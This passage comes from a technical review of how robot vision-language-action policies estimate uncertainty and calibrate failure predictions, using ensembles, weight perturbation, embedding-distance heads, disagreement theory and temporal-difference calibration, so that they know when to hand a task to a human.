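The table's last row needs no second round of training, and Lee and Har built their whole method on this idea. They change a weight matrix $W_0$ to

$$W^{(k)}=W_0+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\top}$$

where $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the matrix, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change, and $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each. Their product has low rank, which means that it changes the output in at most 64 independent directions. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, this takes about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million.

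The original policy controls the robot while four randomly altered copies process the same observation. Each copy keeps its changes for the whole run. All five start from the same noise, and the score is the variance of their actions, averaged over the chunk.

Unlike the members of a real ensemble, which are each trained to fit the demonstrations, these randomly altered copies may not fit them. The score therefore measures how sensitive the action is to the weights. That sensitivity may be high where data are scarce, but it could also be high for a delicate movement that the policy has learned well.

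Lee and Har tested the policy π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects, changes their appearance or alters the surroundings. They ran 500 attempts in each of 12 groups of tasks and measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. Their method averaged 0.866, compared with 0.843 for action-chunk entropy and 0.814 for the variance of five samples from the unaltered policy. It beat the sample variance in all 12 groups, which is good evidence that varying the weights adds information that varying the noise doesn't.

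The advantage over entropy is less consistent, since entropy had the higher AUROC in six of the 12 groups, including all three with long tasks. The altered copies' lowest AUROC was 0.640, in a group where objects had moved and the policy succeeded only 21% of the time. In another test, a real arm trained with a green cup had to pick up a black one. The altered copies had an AUROC of 0.862 in that test, compared with 0.948 for a detector of unfamiliar observations, but it involved only 50 runs of one task.

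The method also depends on the strength of the random changes, $\sigma$. The best value was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation, 0.05 for a different policy and 0.1 for π0.5 on the real arm. Raising it to 0.3 on the real arm lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har need only successful runs to set the alarm threshold, but they chose $\sigma$ by its AUROC, which also requires failed runs. They used ten failed runs on the real arm.

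Both groups got their best results by altering the large vision-language network. When Römer and colleagues altered only the network that generates the movement, balanced accuracy reached at most 62%, compared with 68% when they altered both networks. This suggests that much of the useful disagreement is about what is in the scene and what the instruction means.

### What a moving average removes

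Because Lee and Har average the last five scores, a brief fluctuation counts as noise. A slope treats the same fluctuation as the signal. Three invented runs, each with seven scores, show how far the two can diverge:

| Run | Scores | Highest five-score average | Largest rise between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly high | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gradual increase | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1 |
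| Single spike | 1, 1, 1, 6, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 5 |

With a threshold of 3, an alarm based on the average would go off in the first two runs, and one based on the rise would go off only in the third. The better choice depends on the kind of failure. A robot that doesn't understand its instruction may be uncertain from the start, whereas a slipping object could produce a sudden jump in uncertainty. Lee and Har applied the same averaging to every method they tested, so their results don't show whether averaging discarded useful information.

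### Distance from the training data

Keller and colleagues avoid a second policy altogether. A VLA policy turns each observation into internal lists of numbers, or embeddings. They attach a "head", a small calculation that compares a new embedding with those of the training demonstrations. For a new embedding $z$, let $\mathbf k$ be the list of its similarities to the stored embeddings $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and let $K$ be the table of the stored embeddings' similarities to each other. The score is

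$$u(z)=1-\mathbf k^\top\big(K+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\mathbf k,\qquad k_i=e^{-\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$$

Each similarity $k_i$ is 1 for identical embeddings and almost 0 for distant ones, and $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls. The inverse stops ten nearly identical demonstrations from counting as ten separate pieces of evidence. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.

With one stored embedding at distance $r$, the formula becomes $1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}/(1+\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.001$, the score is 0.001 at the stored embedding, 0.22 at half of $\ell$, 0.63 at $\ell$ and 0.98 at twice $\ell$. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process, a model that becomes more uncertain farther from its data.

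The formula contains no actions, so it can't measure disagreement, and coincidental agreement can't lower its score. The score depends on the embeddings, so if the policy gives an unfamiliar scene nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, the score will be low even when the scenes differ in important ways. A low score also doesn't mean that the policy learned the demonstrated action.

The head scored 500 starting scenes in 0.8 minutes of GPU time. Velocity-field disagreement between two policies took 38.8 minutes, about 50 times as long, using the full version of the ensemble score. The reduced versions that Römer and colleagues designed for monitoring add only 32 to 89 milliseconds to each chunk, so the gap during a run should be smaller.

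Separate heads can also indicate which input is unfamiliar. When Keller and colleagues shifted the hand position reported to the policy by 3 cm, disagreement between two policies detected the change poorly, with an AUROC of 0.62, while a head that received only the robot's position data reached 1.00. Such a head can therefore detect a change that the policies barely respond to, which no derivative of their disagreement could do. But separate heads miss unfamiliar combinations. When the instruction came from another task and named objects absent from the scene, every separate head scored 0.50, because the words and the images were each familiar. Velocity-field disagreement detected the mismatch with an AUROC of 0.97, and a head using the policy's later embeddings reached 1.00.

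### What the LIBERO test rewards

Keller and colleagues repeated the SmolVLA ranking test and found correlations of 0.77 and 0.75 for their two main heads, about the same as the 0.75 for the ensemble's velocity-field disagreement. A score that ignores the observation and just counts the training demonstrations for each task had a higher correlation, 0.82.

The design of the test explains this. Römer and colleagues included demonstrations for three of the ten tasks so that the policy would start with uneven abilities. In the repeat, the policy at first succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at those three tasks and almost never at the other seven. Any score that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with success. Recognising poorly covered tasks is useful because there is no demonstration count for a new setting, such as an unfamiliar kitchen. But a robot deciding whether to ask for help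 usually needs to distinguish easy from difficult situations within one task.

The evidence is much weaker for different starting scenes of the same task. Keller and colleagues compared failures and successes across such scenes after ten rounds of extra training. The better head had an AUROC of 0.61 and velocity-field disagreement had 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. About 44% of the variation in outcomes came from repeated attempts at the same scene, which no score computed before the robot moves can predict.

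These scores can also help choose which demonstrations to collect next. After 75 requests, the policy succeeded in 65.7% of attempts when the choices were based on one of the heads, 61.9% with velocity-field disagreement and 54.7% with random choice. About 29 of the 75 random requests were for demonstrations the policy already had, compared with none of the requests based on the head, so some of the improvement over random choice may come from avoiding repeats.

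### Referring a task to a stronger policy

A robot can also use its uncertainty to decide which tasks to hand over. Keller and colleagues let a robot refer its most uncertain starting scenes to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human. If the original policy succeeds with probability $p$ in some scene and the stronger one with probability $r$, a referral changes the expected success by $r-p$. Referring a scene where both policies would fail therefore doesn't help, however uncertain the robot is.

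Each score received a rating from 0, for referring at random, to 1, for choosing with full hindsight. Across all ten tasks, the heads' ratings were 0.50 and 0.51 and velocity-field disagreement's was 0.48, but the demonstration count again did at least as well, at 0.52. Within individual tasks, no rating exceeded 0.11.

Referral within tasks worked much better when the scenes differed in ways that mattered. In a second experiment, Keller and colleagues disturbed the cameras, instructions and position data, and used a stronger policy trained on the same kinds of disturbance. The better head scored 0.46 and velocity-field disagreement scored 0.40. With the wrist camera blacked out, the original policy never succeeded and the stronger one succeeded half the time. With heavily reworded instructions, they succeeded 13% and 58% of the time, respectively. But a moved camera hurt both policies about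 equally, and when the target object was partly hidden, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the original.

This tests a handoff more realistically than correlation with success does, because it measures what the stronger policy achieves. But it leaves out the hardest part, which is taking over midway through a task. The stronger policy always started from an untouched scene, whereas a surgeon or operator usually takes over when the tissue is already stretched or the cup is already tipping.

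### Learning to recognise failure

None of these scores is trained on failed runs. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to SAFE-CHEM, trains a small network on a VLA policy's embeddings from both successful and failed runs, with one label per run. One version gives each timestep a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values over time. Another uses a recurrent network.

Gu and colleagues trained a failure detector on some tasks and tested it on others, because they wanted it to work on tasks it had never seen. Averaged over four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on new tasks. The variance of ten sampled actions had 0.71, and the best alternative, which compares an embedding's distance from past successes with its distance from past failures, had 0.74. However, a measure based on sampled actions did better than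 the detector on new tasks in two of the four combinations. The detector adds less than a millisecond per prediction.

Learning from failures could reveal that a policy is confidently wrong if its embeddings resemble those from earlier failures, whereas distance from successful demonstrations can't distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. For their real-robot test, Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks. But collecting that many failures would be unacceptable in surgery and expensive with fragile objects. Römer and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it needs failures for training, so it is unclear how it compares with velocity-field disagreement.

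### Slopes and gradients in VLA policies

No published study appears to have tested the variance slope or agreement volatility on an ensemble of VLA policies. The nearest work measures changes in other quantities. Lou and colleagues base their alarm on the slope of a single model's predicted variance, which isn't disagreement. *When Plans Change, Remember* (2026) defines 35 measures of disagreement between one policy's successive plans, rather than between different models, for a system that uses replanning to guide a robot's visual memory. Some of these measures are second-order in the sense used here because they use the average and spread of earlier changes in the same run.

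*VLA-Scope* (2026) examines the largest jump, up or down, in a learned estimate of failure risk during individual runs. In one failed run, the estimate rose from 47.8% to 65.4% in a single step. In other examples, the largest jump was downward or did not cross the alarm threshold, which is a reason for caution about alarms that respond only to sharp rises.

Testing the slope on a VLA policy would take little work, because the methods based on two fine-tuned copies and on randomly altered weights already produce a score for every chunk. Anyone with recorded scores could subtract successive values and compare the slope with the level on the same runs. The interval between scores might limit what the slope can detect. On their real arm, Römer and colleagues executed 15 actions per chunk at 15 actions per second, which gives one score per second, and an object can slip and fall in less time than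 that.

Agreement volatility would be harder to adapt because every copy needs a backward pass, the inputs have no common unit, and a word in the instruction can't shift by a small amount as a point on tissue can. An engineer could calculate a separate gradient for each camera and for the position data, then test these gradients with the disturbances from Keller and colleagues. Those disturbances changed known inputs, so it would be easy to check whether the gradient increased for the right input and whether it identified that input any better than the separate heads already do.

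## What calibration requires of agreement and of second-order distributions

Each experiment so far tested whether disagreement predicted failure for particular robots and tasks. Theory can show when disagreement must predict failure. For classifiers, disagreement provably equals error if the ensemble's probabilities are already calibrated, but checking that condition requires recorded outcomes. Second-order distributions, variance slopes and agreement volatility also need recorded outcomes, for other reasons.

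### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers and compared their answers on new images. Two classifiers that are each wrong on a third of the images could disagree on anywhere from none of them, if they make the same mistakes, to two-thirds, if they never err on the same image. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. When the networks differed only in their starting weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When they also had different training images, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

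To see why this can happen, suppose classifiers predict whether a grasp will hold or slip, and 80% of them predict "hold" for each of 100 grasps. Two classifiers picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of the 100 grasps hold. On each of those 80, 20% of the classifiers are wrong, and on each of the other 20, 80% are wrong. The average error is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. For any share $q$ of classifiers that predict "hold", both rates equal $2q(1-q)$, so they are also equal when averaged over the whole dataset.

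Without calibration, the two rates can be far apart:

| Grasps that hold, out of 100 | Disagreement between two classifiers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 20% |
| 80 (calibrated) | 32% | 32% |
| 50 | 32% | 50% |
| 20 | 32% | 68% |

Disagreement is the same in every row because it depends only on the predictions. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed the ensemble's calibration error, which they measure across all classes.

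For a handoff, the grasps on which all the classifiers agree matter most. Disagreement on these grasps is zero, so calibration requires every unanimous prediction to be correct. Agreement therefore implies correctness only if the ensemble is always right when it is unanimous, and whether it is right is what the robot's operator wanted to find out. This is not safe to assume, because on the slippery floor the simulators' predictions grew closer together as their errors nearly tripled.

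Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and those labels could be used to measure the error directly. They also tested whether calibration carries over between datasets, using 25 networks trained on one set of small photographs. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, both on new images from the same set and on images of the same ten categories from a different source, and it was worse overall on the different source. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high. Ranking by disagreement was more reliable, since error still rose almost linearly with disagreement.

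Disagreement sometimes still equals error under changed conditions. Jiang and colleagues trained each network on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested it on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three of the combinations, and one of the exceptions was training on photographs and testing on sketches. But without labels, an engineer can't tell whether a robot has met a change that preserves the equality or one that breaks it.

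Kirsch and Gal point out that the disagreement rate in this theorem measures total uncertainty, including chance, and not only epistemic uncertainty. If a single calibrated network gives a grasp an 80% chance of holding, two answers drawn at random with those odds will differ 32% of the time.

### Making models agree without making them right

Robot actions are usually continuous, so two policies almost never choose exactly the same action. The squared difference between their actions is therefore a better measure of agreement than a disagreement rate. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) study how to make this difference small. They worry that a prediction seems arbitrary if retraining the model would change it.

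Their starting point is an identity. For two predictions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with average $\bar f$, and a true value $y$,

$$(f_1-f_2)^2=4\left[\frac{(f_1-y)^2+(f_2-y)^2}{2}-(\bar f-y)^2\right]$$

The bracket is the amount by which averaging the two predictions reduces the squared error. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging helps, which can be the same whether the average is right or badly wrong. In this invented example, the correct movement is 10 mm:

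| Model 1 (mm) | Model 2 (mm) | Average (mm) | Squared disagreement (mm²) | Squared error of the average (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 11 | 13 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 23 | 22 | 4 | 144 |

Eaton and colleagues use the identity to prove that several standard training methods drive disagreement towards zero. One of these methods is stacking, which trains $k$ models and combines them with the best linear weights. If two teams do this independently, with data from the same source, their expected squared disagreement is at most

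$$4\,(R_k-R_{2k})$$

where $R_k$ is the expected squared error with $k$ models. Suppose that going from 10 models to 20 would lower the error from 100 mm² to 99 mm². Two independent ten-model systems then differ by about 2 mm or less on a typical input, although each is typically wrong by 10 mm. Agreement of this kind only means that doubling the system would barely improve it.

Eaton and colleagues describe an extreme case in which almost every available model is useless and a rare one is perfect. If one model in a thousand is perfect, a stack of ten has about a 1% chance of including one, and doubling the stack raises that chance to only about 2%. Independent stacks therefore agree closely, even though nearly all of them have large errors.

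They prove similar bounds for neural networks and decision trees of increasing size, provided that training finds nearly the best model of each size. In gradient boosting, which adds small models one at a time to correct the remaining errors, disagreement falls in proportion to the number of rounds. The bounds apply on average to inputs from the same source as the training data, so disagreement can still rise on unfamiliar inputs, and an ensemble could still detect them. But if an error comes from something the input doesn't contain, such as tissue stiffness, larger models can agree more closely without removing it. A drop in ensemble variance after a change in model size is therefore weak evidence that the robot has become safer, and any alarm threshold on the variance needs to be reset.

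### Two ensembles with the same average forecast

Second-order distributions are meant to keep chance and ignorance apart. An ensemble provides a rough one if each member's forecast has equal weight. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the law of total variance to such forecasts. If $Y$ is 1 when a grasp holds and 0 when it slips, and $\Theta$ is the forecast probability, which varies across the ensemble, then

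$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb E\big[\Theta(1-\Theta)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(\Theta)$$

The first term is again the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. Two invented ensembles with the same mean forecast can divide the same total differently:

| Ensemble | Forecasts that the grasp will hold | Mean | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |
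| B | 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 40% | 70% | 0.138 | 0.072 | 0.210 |

If the 70% is correct on average, a robot that must grasp now has a 30% risk of failure in both cases. The split matters when the robot can wait, because another scan or a light touch might show which of B's members is right, whereas A's members already agree that the outcome is mostly chance.

Sale and colleagues prefer variance to the more common entropy-based measures partly because its epistemic part depends only on the spread of the forecasts. The variance-based value is 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether forecasts are spread evenly between 30% and 70% or between 60% and 100%. The entropy-based value rises from 0.04 for the first range to 0.07 for the second, although both ranges are equally wide. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach to other proper scoring rules, which are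 losses that a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true probability. Each rule divides the uncertainty differently. For ensemble B, the epistemic share is 34% with variance and 36% with entropy, neither of which is the true share.

Sale and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true uncertainty to compare their results with, so they tested whether the measures help to reject misclassified images and detect unfamiliar ones. With ensembles of five networks, variance and entropy performed about equally well. These tests check how the measures rank images, but not whether the sizes of the two parts of the uncertainty are correct.

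### Why minimising a loss gives the wrong spread

An ensemble's spread is a by-product of random differences in training. Some methods instead train a single network to output a second-order distribution directly, which takes less compute than running an ensemble. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that a common way of training these networks rewards false certainty.

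The usual loss draws forecasts $\theta$ from the predicted distribution and averages their penalties. With a squared penalty, a distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1, the loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\theta-y)^2\big]=(m-y)^2+v$$

Whatever the outcome, the cheapest variance is zero, as it was in the walking robot's simulator.

Bengs and colleagues illustrate the result with a coin. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the loss is lowest for a network that is certain that the probability of heads is exactly 70%. The same prediction minimizes the loss after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, although there is a hundred times as much evidence. A Bayesian calculation distinguishes the two cases because it combines the data with a prior, a distribution chosen before any tosses. If the prior treats all probabilities as equally likely, the standard deviation of the result is 13 percentage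 points after 10 tosses and 1.4 after 1,000. But a prior equivalent to 100 earlier tosses, half of them heads, would give 5 points after the same 10 tosses, so the data alone don't determine the epistemic uncertainty.

Their later paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), extends the argument beyond particular losses. It concludes that no loss seems to reward an honest second-order distribution the way proper scoring rules reward an honest probability. The difficulty is that nothing observable corresponds to the spread of a learner's beliefs. A coin, for example, has one true probability of heads, and tossing it produces heads and tails rather than a sample of probabilities.

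These results don't apply directly to ordinary ensembles, whose members each learn from a standard loss. But that loss doesn't reward the members for having the right spread either. Consistent with this, the one-standard-deviation range of the walking robot's ensemble contained only 4.6% of true values.

### Several outcomes for the same input

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) avoids this difficulty by using several independent labels for each input and judging a second-order distribution against all the inputs that receive the same prediction. The true probabilities vary across those inputs, so the predicted distribution can be compared with their actual spread.

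Suppose a robot predicts a 50% chance of success in each of 100 scenes. Either chance decides every attempt, or half of the scenes are easy and half are impossible:

| True situation | Successes, one attempt per scene | Scenes in which two attempts end differently |
|---|---|---|
| Every scene has a 50% chance | About 50 | About 50 |
| 50 scenes always succeed, 50 always fail | 50 | 0 |

Telling the two situations apart requires at least two attempts in the same scene. In a scene with success probability $\theta$, two attempts differ with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$, so half the share of differing pairs estimates the aleatoric part in Sale and colleagues' formula. With suitable data, the method guarantees that the predicted aleatoric uncertainty matches the true average over those inputs. More labels per input reveal more about the shape of the distribution, but the number of examples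 needed grows with $m^k$, where $m$ is the number of possible labels and $k$ is the number of labels per input. With two labels per input, this factor is 4 for success or failure and 65,536 for one action component divided into 256 bins.

Robot data rarely include repeated attempts at the same scene. In a simulator, an engineer can restore a scene exactly, and Keller and colleagues' repeated attempts at the same scenes are the right kind of data. But a simulator has only the randomness that its designers included. If it has none, a deterministic policy will produce the same outcome every time it attempts a scene, even if the outcome might vary on a real robot.

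Exact repeats are much harder to obtain on hardware. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, estimate that even their study of ordinary calibration would have taken thousands of real robot runs. Tissue doesn't return to exactly the same state after it is pulled, and a needle hole is permanent. Approximate repeats would mix chance with small differences between scenes, so the aleatoric part would look too large.

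Action labels may be easier to collect than outcomes. Several surgeons could look at the same recorded image and each mark the movement they would make, without touching any tissue. If half chose to go left around an obstacle and half right, the labels would show that an ensemble's spread at that point reflects a real choice. This would help interpret disagreement between policies, but it wouldn't measure how often either movement succeeds.

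### Turning a slope into a probability

A variance slope and an agreement volatility are calculated exactly from the models' outputs, so neither has a separate true value to compare it with. No recorded outcome could show that a slope of −0.3 mm² should have been −0.4 mm². An engineer can calibrate them only by converting them into something observable, either an alarm with a known false-alarm rate, as conformal prediction provides, or a probability of success.

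The surgical trials provide enough data to convert the robot's requests for help into rough probabilities of success. With the positional threshold, 15 of the 17 trials without a request succeeded, and 4 of the 23 trials with a request would have succeeded without help. The robot could therefore report an 88% chance of success when it doesn't request help and a 17% chance of succeeding unaided when it does. The groups are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 64% to 99% and 5% to 39%.

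The Brier score measures how good such probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. If $F$ is the stated probability and $\eta(F)$ is the actual success rate among runs with that probability, the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(F-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(F-\eta(F))^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[\eta(F)(1-\eta(F))\big]$$

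The first part is the calibration error. The second is small when the stated probabilities separate successes from failures. A surgical robot that stated 47.5% before every trial would have no calibration error on those 40 trials, but its Brier score would be 0.249 and its forecasts would be useless for deciding when to ask. The two probabilities based on the slope lower the score to 0.127. (That is somewhat optimistic, because the same trials supplied the probabilities and the test.)

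Platt scaling gives a finer conversion. It passes a score $s$ through an S-shaped curve,

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}}$$

and chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit recorded successes and failures. John Platt devised it for support vector machines, so it could also convert the score with which VAD-Net chooses between robot and human. With the invented values $\alpha=-6$ and $\beta=-2$, the four invented surgical trials from earlier would come out as follows:

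| Trial | Variance before and after the first movement | Slope | Chance of success | If a missed failure counts as 2 needless requests | If it counts as 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.2 | −0.8 | 94% | Continue | Continue |
| B | 0.9, 0.4 | −0.5 | 73% | Continue | Ask |
| C | 1.1, 1.0 | −0.1 | 20% | Ask | Ask |
| D | 0.2, 0.05 | −0.15 | 25% | Ask | Ask |

The last two columns follow from how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless request. If a missed failure is as bad as seven needless requests, the robot should ask whenever its chance of success is below 7/8, or 87.5%. If it is as bad as two, the limit is 2/3. A hospital that revised this comparison could adjust the limit without running new trials.

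Converting the metric to a probability doesn't add information. Platt scaling leaves the order of the trials unchanged, so trial D still triggers a request even though its models agree closely throughout. A curve fitted to both the variance and its slope could correct this. Likewise, zero volatility can mean reliable agreement, coincidental agreement or constant disagreement. Converting volatility alone would give all three the same probability, which could be correct on average but wrong for each case.

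### Confidence in vision-language-action policies

For VLA policies that pick actions from a list, the average probability of the chosen entries can serve as the robot's confidence, without an ensemble. Zollo and Zemel compared this confidence, taken before the first movement, with success in 22 combinations of policy and simulated task group, each with 500 runs. They sorted the runs into 12 bins by confidence and averaged the gaps between each bin's mean confidence and its success rate.

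For the policy OpenVLA, the gap was 6 percentage points on one set of tasks and 38 on another, where it succeeded only 53% of the time. UniVLA had a gap of 16 points on tasks it completed 97% of the time, so its confidence must have been mostly too low. Small gaps are hard to measure even with 500 runs, because each of the 12 groups contains only about 42. With that few runs per group, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated policy with an 80% success rate a gap of about 5 points.

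Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction narrowed OpenVLA's gaps. The robot still followed the original wording. The last column of the table is calculated from the success rates:

| OpenVLA task group | Success rate | Gap, original wording | Gap, 20 rewordings | Brier score, original | Brier score, rewordings | Brier score if the robot always states its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
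| Spatial | 82.8% | 8.8 points | 5.3 points | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| Object | 88.0% | 6.0 points | 3.6 points | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 15.1 points | 11.6 points | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |

In two of the three groups, predicting the overall success rate before every run would have worked better than using the robot's own confidence, even with the rewordings. This requires knowing the success rate, but it suggests that the robot's confidence before its first movement did little to predict which runs would fail.

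Zollo and Zemel also fitted Platt scaling on 100 runs and tested it on another 400. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between action components, and a separate curve for each component worked better than a single curve for their average. The same may apply to positional and rotational slopes, which behaved differently in the surgical trials.

A conversion that works at one point in a run may fail at another. OpenVLA's confidence was best calibrated about halfway through a run and less well calibrated towards the end. By that stage, the policy can assign high confidence to its next movement even though the robot has knocked over a bottle and can no longer complete the task. Zollo and Zemel could measure progress because they knew how long each run had lasted, but a working robot would have to estimate its progress.

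### Learning from the next prediction

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, train a small network to estimate the probability of success throughout a run from the history so far, $h_t$, which can consist of the policy's action probabilities or its internal embeddings. They prove that the network with the lowest Brier score at each step is the policy's value function, which for tasks that either succeed or fail is the probability of eventual success given $h_t$.

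They also explain why training needs recorded successes and failures, not just correct actions. Suppose a robot learned from experts who opened and closed the gripper at random while the arm was moving freely. The policy will be uncertain about the gripper at those moments, but that uncertainty has nothing to do with whether the robot succeeds. Ensemble variance could be high then for the same reason.

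The simplest training method compares every prediction in a run with the final outcome. Temporal-difference training uses the outcome $y$ only for the last prediction, and compares each earlier one with the prediction that follows it:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2+\big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2$$

Each temporal-difference update moves the earlier prediction towards the later one, which stays fixed. Suppose 80% of runs succeed once the robot has grasped a cup, and one run reaches that point but then fails by bad luck. Training on final outcomes pushes the early predictions in that run towards 0%. Temporal-difference training pushes them towards roughly 80%, because the later prediction reflects the outcomes of the other runs.

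The table compares the two methods on tasks that were not used to train the network. Both use the recurrent network from SAFE, a failure detector trained on a policy's embeddings. Always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Policy and setting | Brier score, final outcomes | Brier score, temporal difference | AUROC, final outcomes | AUROC, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
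| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0, simulated | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| OpenVLA, real arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Temporal-difference training improved the Brier score in five of the six settings, but in two of those five it made the ranking of failures worse. Improving the predicted probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee a better failure alarm.

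How a signal is converted into a probability of success can matter more than which signal is used. In simulation, OpenVLA's average action probability had a Brier score of 0.364 on new tasks when used directly as the chance of success. A network trained with temporal differences on only the action probabilities scored 0.197, better than the SAFE network, which had access to the policy's embeddings. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues didn't test ensemble variance, but a recurrent network could receive it at every step in the same way and learn the slope.

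The slope of a calibrated probability also has a natural reference value, zero, which the slope of a variance lacks. If a robot states the correct chance of success given everything it has observed, the expected change over the next step is zero. For example, a chance of 70% might have a 60% probability of rising to 90% and a 40% probability of falling to 40%, which averages to 70%. If the stated chance falls on average after the third movement, the earlier values were too high. A correct probability already accounts for past changes, so an alarm on its slope would add nothing to an alarm on its level. Real predictors are not perfectly calibrated, but this ideal case suggests using the variance slope as an input to the conversion into a probability and basing the handoff on that probability.

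Every conversion depends on the runs used to fit it. The real-arm data for π0-FAST, which came from the SAFE study, contain equal numbers of successes and failures, so a network trained on them would probably be too pessimistic about a robot that rarely fails. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied a predictor trained on OpenVLA's simulated tasks to the same type of policy on a real arm, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. A surgical robot that moves to a new procedure would need new recorded outcomes, including failures, before anyone could rely on its stated chance of success.
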